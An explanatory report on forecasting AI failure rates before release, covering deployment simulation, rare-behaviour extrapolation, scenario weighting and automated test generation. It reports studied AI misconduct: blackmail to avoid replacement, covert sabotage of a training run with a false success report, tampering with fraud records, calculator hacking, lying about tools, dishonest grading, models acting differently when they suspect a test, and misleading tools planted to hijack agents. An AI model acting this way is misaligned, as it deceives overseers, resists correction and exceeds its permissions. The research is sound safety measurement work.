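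The experiments do not show a stable link of this kind. Qwen refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Llama refused 76%, but with tools Qwen made unsafe calls on 54% of them and Llama on 29%. If every request a model did not refuse in chat counts as a failure, the ratio of failures with tools to failures in chat ranges from about 0.3 for Command R to 2.2 for Qwen. These ratios come from deliberately harmful requests with failure rates of 11% or more, and they may be quite different for ordinary customers and failure rates near 0.1%.

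Results with one set of tools do not reliably predict results with another either. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made forbidden tool calls in 2% to 33% of runs in five of Cartagena and Teixeira's six settings. In the sixth, which involved managing computer infrastructure, it did so in 51%. An upper limit of 33%, based on the other five settings, would not have held there.

The retailer could check the factor of two on refunds, but this would take about 1,500 refunds without a failure. Those refunds would directly bound the failure rate at 0.2%, so the retailer would no longer need the factor. Carry-over saves work only if the retailer can establish the factor on earlier tools and then apply it to a new one.

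The retailer would then have to sample tool launches rather than individual uses, and record for each launch whether the failure rate stayed within twice the rate in chat. If it did in all of 20 launches, the retailer could be 95% confident that the rate would exceed that limit in at most about 14% of similar launches. Each launch would need its own test of 1,500 uses, so the retailer would need 30,000 uses without a failure.

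Even then, the next tool would have to resemble a random draw from the same series. A cautious company might first connect tools that only read data and leave the ones that move money until last. Its record would then consist mostly of easy cases, and the bound might not hold for a tool that issues refunds.

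## Forecasting from past traffic

A launch that adds no new tools is an easier case, because the new model will probably serve many of the same people as the old one, and its developer already has records of what they asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method, called deployment simulation, replays the openings of past conversations to the new model.

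### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate, which is the model awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
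4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for its graders, which are language models that check each reply for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a customer asked the retailer's assistant where a parcel was, read the answer and then asked for the driver's phone number. In a replay, the new model receives the conversation up to and including the second question, and answers it. The old model's first answer stays in place, so the new model continues a conversation that another model began. The replay also doesn't show how the customer would have reacted to the new answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not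 noticeably improve the forecasts.

With replay, the developer does not have to write down a reference distribution, because a random sample of old conversations contains the whole mix of uses in roughly the right proportions, including types that nobody has named. The graders' instructions have to stay fixed, because a stricter grader after release would make the forecasts look too low even if the model behaved as expected.

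The study used about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allowed it. It left out business accounts, other companies' products built on its models, its coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

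### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This set covers only nine categories of forbidden content. The other method assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the challenging extremism prompts, so the scores could not indicate a direction. For smaller changes, the simulation had no advantage, predicting 8 of 14 directions correctly compared with 9 for the challenging prompts. Only four of the 13 large changes came with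 GPT-5.4, and the other nine came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed retrospectively.

The forecast rates were usually close to the true rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

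| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have given an error of about a factor of three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

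Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better overall than assuming unchanged rates. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable each forecast made the actual counts, so common kinds of misbehaviour weigh heavily. The simulation's success on lying about tools and its failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine.

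The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but those did not beat either simpler method by a statistically significant margin. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered the forecasts they published on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before the release. The final comparison with challenging prompts narrowly favours the simulation (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcome, although the correction made their own method look less good.

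The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a replay would have revealed it before release. But it was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind the researchers know of in that period, so this success is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer kinds.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used its size to calculate something close to a guarantee. A kind of misbehaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of replies should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are at most ten new kinds this common, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The researchers could therefore be 95% confident that no new kind was that common, provided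 that the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times. They did not test that assumption, and the result covers two weeks of past traffic.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a replay

Replay also reduces evaluation awareness, which could make a model behave better in tests than in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of traditional tests. Its explanations suggest that it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

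Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before each reply for explicit remarks about being in a safety test. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of tests designed to reveal misbehaviour.

These large differences make replayed conversations much better evidence about ordinary use. But the comparison used GPT-5.2's own conversations. A candidate normally continues conversations begun by its predecessor, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. A search of written reasoning would also miss any awareness the model did not write down.

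### How much the change in traffic mattered

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations and on openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations.

Suppose a simulation on old openings gives a rate of 10 in 100,000, a simulation on new openings gives 12, and the real rate is 30. Both simulations use the same model and software, so the factor of 1.2 between them comes from the change in traffic. The new openings match the real traffic, so the factor of 2.5 between 12 and 30 comes from the unrealistic simulation. The two factors multiply to give the full error, a factor of three. If the two errors pointed in opposite directions, they would partly cancel.

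The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mostly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that changed traffic alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any of the 20 categories. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This suggests that forecasts should use the most recent traffic, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

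Williams and colleagues ran a much harsher test by replaying 100,000 old conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users received free access to earlier OpenAI models and agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic, and most categories had an average error within a factor of three. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often on the old chats as it did in real use.

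Forecasts from chats two to three years old were only moderately worse than forecasts from recent ones. This is the strongest evidence that uses shift less than the argument about capability gains suggests, at least in ways that affect failure rates. A plausible reason the older chats remained useful is that many of these failures depend more on the model than on the topic. A model that tends to overstate its certainty may do so whether the question is about tax or gardening. The total-variation bound would have been useless here, since hardly any conversation from 2023 recurs word for word in 2026.

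The evidence is weaker for agents. Six of the categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, are closely tied to tool use. Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. The size of the gap is uncertain, because that number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes all six. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure. The old chats have little in common with an agent's work, since about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

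There are also three reasons for caution about the factor of 2.5. GPT-5.2's conversations were only six weeks to three and a half months older than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI's filters removed conversations from Codex and other companies' products, where new affordances are most likely to appear. And the estimate comes from comparing two runs of a simulation that largely failed to reproduce calculator hacking. If the simulation suppresses a behaviour, it may also hide how much new traffic would have increased it.

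Williams and colleagues similarly say that their results are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances". The forecasts hold for the traffic in the sample, but a new connector or kind of product can change the traffic at once.

### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. When an agent reads a file or queries a website, the result depends on what was there at the time, which may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harms that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the results of the tool calls.

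Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.5. They gave the simulating model a record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of each task and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, compared with the 50% expected from a judge that cannot tell them apart.

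The realism score depends on the judge as well as the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, repeated the comparison using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge, and the simulated version won 42% of the time. Matching the real misbehaviour rates is more important, and the simulated rates came close when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks.

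The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' use then showed a rise of similar size. This is a success for forecasting agents' behaviour, but the forecast did not rest only on the old model's traffic, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

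OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another simulation, with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 simulations, OpenAI judged misbehaviour partly by reading the model's reasoning. If it did the same for Astra, some of the drop may be due only to misbehaviour being harder to detect.

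Some customers probably asked for a refund between January and March, when the assistant could only explain how to apply for one. To get some evidence about refunds before the launch, the retailer could replay those requests with the new assistant and a simulated payment service, and count how often the assistant would have sent the money to the wrong account.

But most of the material that made OpenAI's simulation realistic would be missing. The assistant has never made a payment, so there are no earlier runs or database of payment calls to draw on, although records of refunds made by staff might help. Past requests would also be unrepresentative, because a fraudster had no reason to ask a text-only assistant for money but may try as soon as the assistant can make payments.

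### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Replay cannot measure failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs in one in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extract more information from each test query. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different replies. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a reply to it shows a particular behaviour. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once, a test with one reply per query will almost certainly record a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 0.01%. Testers can estimate this probability by generating many replies.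 In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

They then looked at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches, so the riskiest 0.1% of queries are at or above Q(1,000). For large n, they found that approximately

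−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that testers estimate from the riskiest test queries. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. With logarithms to base 10, −log Q(n) is 4 for a probability of one in 10,000 and 2 for one in 100.

For example, suppose testers try 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million, and the riskiest query has a probability of one in 10,000. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −log Q(n) halves from 8 to 4, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase in n.

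| Share of queries | −log Q(n) | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 test queries looked dangerous, yet the worst of 100,000 similar queries should produce the behaviour about 10% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the riskiest test query had a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour instead, the same calculation would give about 1.1%. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest queries rather than to two points, but they acknowledge that chance differences between test sets still affect their forecasts.

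Experiments with the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the highest risk among 90,000 queries was forecast from a test set of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test set sizes and models, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test sets, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would have cost too much.

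In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model would take. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. They also found that harmless rewording can greatly change the risk. For one model, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an elicitation probability of about one in a million, while a paraphrase had a probability of 19%.

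Both studies extend a test to more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and say they did not study shifts between the two. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the highest risks among unseen queries. But they had made 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and divided them at random, so nearly every unseen query was a paraphrase of something in the test.

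For the retailer, 1,000 questions about parcels could help forecast the worst of 100,000 such questions, but they could not help with refunds. While the assistant has no payment tool, the probability that it sends money to the wrong account is zero for every query, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

### What a track record adds

A forecast that someone has repeatedly checked deserves more trust than an untested one, but it still does not limit how bad the outcome can be. To turn the GPT-5.4 forecasts into upper limits that all held, OpenAI would have had to multiply each of them by about 21. The limit on lying about tools would then have been 4.2% of replies, when the true rate was 0.2%. OpenAI could learn the necessary factor only after the release, and the next model might need a larger one.

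The track record is also short, because the 60 forecasts that Williams and colleagues compared with real rates came from only three releases. The 20 forecasts for each release share the same software and traffic, so one flaw can make many of them wrong at once. Even if all three releases had gone well, and were a random sample of similar releases, OpenAI could be 95% confident only that at most 63% of such releases would go badly.

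A forecasting record is also specific to the procedure that produced it. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but later said it could not fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation so much. It says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future. Until then, each major improvement to the simulation may make the next forecast better but also remove some of the evidence for trusting it.

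If the retailer had correctly forecast the rate of leaked addresses for 20 quarters in a row, it would have good reason to trust the forecast for the next quarter, but much less if it connected the payment system at the start of that quarter. It could not tell from the 20 past results that this launch was different, whereas a guarantee has to include the conditions under which it holds.

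## Scenario sets written in advance

Past traffic contains no refunds issued by the assistant, so the retailer could instead describe the situations it expects after the launch and test the assistant in them. A scenario set is a collection of such descriptions that stands in for future uses. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and the damage it would do. A test can show what an AI system does in a scenario, but not how likely the scenario is.

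Tests on a scenario set can support three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. **Failure is possible.** The assistant has sent a refund to the wrong account in this situation at least once.
2. **Failure occurs at a certain rate within a scenario.** When customers ask for refunds by email, about 1% go to the wrong account.
3. **Failure occurs at a certain rate in future use.** About 4% of next year's refunds will go to the wrong account.

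A single failure shows that failure is possible. To measure the failure rate within a scenario, testers have to repeat the test and decide what varies between runs. Kaplan and Garrick point out that each scenario on a list is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. "A customer asks for a refund by email" covers both honest and forged requests, and the failure rate depends on the mix. Estimating the failure rate in future use also requires weighting each scenario by the share of future uses that will fit it.

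### Where the weights come from

Suppose the retailer expects refund requests to reach the assistant in three ways. Customers may type them in the chat window, send them by email or have their own AI agents make them. Testers simulate 1,000 requests of each kind and find 2, 10 and 100 refunds sent to the wrong account. If w is the weight of a scenario and f its failure rate, then

total failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

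The retailer's records show how customers ask staff for refunds today, and an expert has guessed how they will ask next year.

| Source of weights | Chat (fails 0.2%) | Email (fails 1%) | Customers' agents (fail 10%) | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present traffic | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.28% |
| Expert judgement | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4.2% |
| Equal weighting | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.7% |
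| Worst scenario | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The expert's weights give a total 15 times as high as the weights from present traffic do, although the test results are the same. More testing would barely narrow the gap, because even a million simulated requests of each kind would only make the estimates of the three failure rates more precise.

Of these sources, only present traffic is based on counts, but it gives no weight to uses that do not exist yet. An expert can give them some weight, though the answer may depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment described in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025), participants estimated extreme outcomes for the forces that might shape a scenario. Asking for "probable" or "plausible" values made no significant difference, but asking for "surprising" ones did.

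Even with equal weights, the total depends on how the testers divide the list. If they split customers' agents into shopping agents and fraudsters' agents, with a 10% failure rate in each, the total rises from 3.7% to 5.3%. Reporting the failure rate in the worst scenario requires no weights. Apart from sampling error, no mix of these three scenarios can produce a total above 10%. That limit may be far too pessimistic, and it doesn't cover scenarios that the testers left out.

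Kaplan and Garrick would represent uncertainty about a weight as a range of possible frequencies, each with a probability. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that customers' agents will make at most 40% of the requests. The retailer can then be 90% sure that the total is at most 4.6%, even if all the other requests come by email. But this 90% measures the expert's belief, unlike the 95% attached to a test result, so a claim that combines the two is no more reliable than the expert.

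### A guarantee over tools that nobody has published yet

A scenario can also be a random process that generates new situations. Yeon and colleagues use one in LLMCert-T, their method for certifying tool selection. Agents often choose tools from a public registry that anyone can add to. Testing an agent on today's registry does not show what it will do when someone publishes a misleading tool next month, so LLMCert-T specifies a process for producing future tools and tests the agent on samples from it.

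The agents in the study choose a tool in two stages. A search program compares the user's request with 300 tools and shortlists ten, and a language model then reads their names and descriptions and picks one. LLMCert-T works as follows:

1. Testers choose a specification, which defines a successful choice and the kind of tools to add. In "distractor selection", for example, the added tools look authoritative but do not do the job.
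2. A second language model writes five such tools for a request. Depending on the specification, fixed rules then make them more convincing, for instance by adding "v2" or "[official]".
3. The agent makes its choice. The second model learns which tool the agent picked and writes five replacements, for up to ten rounds.
4. The trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses well in every round.
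5. After 1,000 independent trials, a standard formula turns the number of successes into a 95% upper bound on the success rate.

In the main distractor test, about 180 of the 1,000 trials succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 20% on the success rate. The bound was also 20% when near-copies of a suitable tool crowded it out of the shortlist. It was 65% when the added tools asked for administrator rights, 73% when their descriptions contained warnings meant to make the agent refuse, and 75% when they did a related but different job. Without added tools, the four language models in the study chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time.

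Comparing 20% with 77% exaggerates the effect of the added tools, because the 77% is for one good choice and the 20% is for ten in a row. After one round, the bounds for distractors and near-copies were 50% and 55%. But repetition does not explain the whole drop, since the bounds for warnings and for related jobs stayed above 70% after ten rounds.

Yeon and colleagues also tried five defences. Removing near-copies before the search raised the bound for that attack from 20% to 45%, but the bound fell to 24% once the second model took the defence into account. Under the same conditions, no defence kept the bound for distractors or near-copies above 27%.

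These certificates show poor performance, but the same method could support a safety guarantee for a better agent. If that agent succeeded in all 1,000 trials, testers could be 95% confident that its true failure rate is at most 0.3%.

The bound applies to future tools that nobody has listed, but only to those this process would produce, and in the same proportions. The process adds five tools at a time, for up to ten rounds, to a fixed pool of 300, using a particular language model, instructions and rules. Changing these details can change the bound, which for distractors is 9% when the process adds ten tools at a time and 39% when it adds one. A substantially different pool requires a new test, and a more capable model might write tools that fool the agent more often. The added tools are only descriptions, so the bound covers which tool an agent chooses but not what happens when it runs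 one.

LLMCert-T therefore gives a rate within a scenario. To get a rate in future use, someone would also have to estimate how often real publishers will add tools like these.

### Simulated workplaces

Researchers have also written scenarios for jobs that AI systems do not do yet. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 in a "hypothetical future use case" in which it operated a computer and handled all of a company's email without human approval. When the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it sent him a veiled threat to expose the affair. The researchers then ran a text-only version 100 times with each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

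One such message shows that the failure is possible, but the percentages apply only to this scenario. When the researchers removed the conflict between the agent's assigned goal and the company's plans, GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 80% to about zero, but Claude Opus 4's dropped only to 86%. A small addition to the original prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%. When there was neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

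Anthropic did not expect such behaviour to be common in practice, and at the time it knew of no real cases. Its researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They had removed other options, so the agent had to choose between harm and failure. They had also put the important facts close together, which may have made the models more likely to use them, since prominent details in a story usually matter later.

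Another result suggests the test could underestimate the danger. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. A model's stated conclusion may not match what it registers internally, so this is weak evidence that more realistic scenarios would produce higher rates.

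Lynch and colleagues tested newer models on new scenarios in summer 2026, using the auditing tool Petri. In their main comparisons, they ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected that a planned training run would leave another model unable to withdraw its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one case it replaced data for the training run with zeros and then reported that the training run had succeeded. The other eleven models each interfered in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs and told the team every time except once, when Kimi K2.6 acted covertly.

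Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models. If a behaviour appears in 19 of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its rate is 76% to 99%. By the same method, a model that never interfered covertly in 20 runs could still do so up to 16% of the time.

More runs would narrow these intervals but would not turn the results into rates for ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for failures. They refined the training scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model may have a low rate because nobody looked for the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. Suppose testers try 200 scenarios, and a model misbehaves in 95% of runs in one of them and never in the rest. Its average rate is about 0.5%, but a case study of that one scenario would give 95%.

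Small details can also change the failure rate within a scenario. In another experiment, Claude models graded transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade in 74.4% of cases when told that an honest grade would help train future models not to refuse, and in 3.3% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence. A scenario described only as "a model grades another model's work" would therefore not have a single failure rate.

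Rankings also depend on the weights. In a scenario about fraud, a company's founder asks the agent to help conceal a payment to himself. Grok 4.3 tampered with the company's records in 19 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6. In the training scenario, Grok interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 19. If these were the only two scenarios, Gemini would have the lower weighted total when the fraud scenario had more than about 55% of the weight, and Grok would have the lower total when it had less.

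### Whether a list of scenarios is complete

A list of scenarios can be incomplete even if every scenario on it is weighted correctly. Nuclear engineers have argued about this since the 1970s, when the Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. According to a history from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the study's summary presented very low probabilities with more confidence than its limited data justified. A review committee later praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". Kaplan and Garrick describe the more basic criticism that any list is finite, so the real danger may be one the analysts never thought of.

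Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a catch-all category, "other", and estimating its frequency as for any listed category. The evidence is the years that this plant and similar ones have operated without an accident in this category. For example, if similar plants have run for a total of 3,000 years without an unlisted accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the frequency of such accidents of 0.1% per plant per year, at 95% confidence.

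This method can underestimate the risk of unlisted accidents, because engineers add each one to the list as soon as it happens and the count for "other" stays at zero. Suppose three accidents during those 3,000 years were not on the list when they happened. Once all three are added, the calculation again gives 0.1%. It would be better to keep counting them as "other", which gives an upper bound of about 0.26%.

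The retailer has no record of its own, because its assistant has never issued a refund. It could look at other retailers whose assistants already make payments, as Kaplan and Garrick did with similar plants. But it would have to explain why their customers, tools and limits are similar enough to its own.

A developer can argue that a list of scenarios is complete by choosing headings that leave no gaps, such as "requests by chat", "requests by email" and "payments started in any other way". But a heading as broad as the last one provides no failure rate for the cases that nobody thought to test.

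Two teams can also estimate how many scenarios they have missed by writing lists separately and comparing them. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's scenarios. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, there are about 50 in total, and the two teams together have missed about four. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently. Teams with similar training tend to miss the same scenarios, so the true total is probably higher.

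Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, note that different methods can also produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Even after long study, regulators may doubt that a list is complete. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that Finland's nuclear regulator said the scenarios for a planned nuclear waste repository might partly lack "comprehensiveness".

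Nearly four decades after his paper with Kaplan, Garrick still considered incompleteness the leading criticism of quantitative risk analysis (*The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, 2018). He thought that engineers already knew how to make more complete assessments but did not do so because regulations did not require it. One of his examples is the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which one reactor lost its cooling because people had not fully understood how its valves would behave under degraded conditions. Valves were a known hazard, so more thorough analysis might have found this problem. Garrick also wanted assessments to model how a plant would recover from an accident. Recovery plans can help even when nobody foresaw the cause.

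Established safety engineering supplements the scenario list with other measures. In its guidance, the NRC calls the possibility that the list is incomplete "completeness uncertainty" and recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action. It also refers to bounding analyses, which use deliberately pessimistic estimates for sources of risk that a model leaves out. The retailer's payment limits serve a similar purpose, since they also apply in scenarios that nobody listed.

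Past lists of AI risks have a mixed record. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what happened after the company gave outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as misleading political content and, with its programming models, malware. It later stopped hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse. It had anticipated the rest but given it too little weight, because it did not expect it to be so common.

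OpenAI also misjudged a danger that was on its list. It limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence campaigns had used long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think short posts might be the greater risk.

The OpenClaw agent's attack on Shambaugh came within a year of the 2025 blackmail scenario. This makes the scenario look better in hindsight, but a single match picked out afterwards is weak evidence of foresight. A fair test would fix a full list of scenarios and their weights in advance, then compare them with everything that happened, including incidents the list missed.

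## Test inputs generated by models

The retailer's refund scenarios are only descriptions. To run the assistant in them thousands of times, someone has to write the customers' messages, the orders they mention and the payment service's replies for each run. A language model can write all of this, even if the tools do not exist yet and there is no past traffic to replay.

Ruan and colleagues published ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, in 2023. It uses a language model to simulate the tools. The model reads a description of a tool, such as one for banking, and makes up a plausible result each time the tested agent calls the tool, so nobody has to build it first. The made-up results might be impossible in reality, so the researchers had people check whether the failures found in testing were realistic.

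### From a description to a scored transcript

Later systems also generate the situations and the users. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. The person running the test writes a seed, a configuration file that describes the behaviour and sets options such as the length of the conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

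1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and any example transcripts, and explains how the behaviour might appear.
2. In the ideation stage, it writes scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, including the user, the setting and the tested model's instructions.
3. In the rollout stage, it plays the user and the tools while the tested model responds. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
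4. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

For the retailer, the behaviour might be sending a refund to someone who is not entitled to it. The ideation stage might produce a scenario in which a customer's former partner can still log in to the account. In the rollout, the model would write the former partner's messages and the payment service's confirmation, and the judge would score what the assistant did. Because the simulated user is trying to provoke the failure, an elicitation rate of 20% does not mean that 20% of ordinary conversations would go wrong.

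To check Bloom, its developers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. The next best had 0.75. Both figures may be too high, because the developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

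They also instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery, and compared each instructed model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine behaviours, but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. Bloom can therefore detect strong tendencies from about 50 conversations, but these results do not show that it can measure a failure rate near 0.1%.

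Petri, the auditing tool used in the summer 2026 case studies, searches more broadly. Each seed is a short instruction to an auditor model. The auditor improvises the user, the tools and their results, and can go back and try another approach. Researchers can use Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Anthropic has since combined the two in Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools.

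### Asking a model to list uses

With Bloom and Petri, someone must first name a behaviour or a situation. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) started instead from a technology, facial recognition, and asked GPT-4 to list its uses. They named 46 areas of life, such as education and social media, because they expected that the model would otherwise list only the best-known uses. It produced 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely. Practitioners who reviewed the list judged the other 130 realistic. The list covered 72 of the 75 uses that the researchers had found in published articles.

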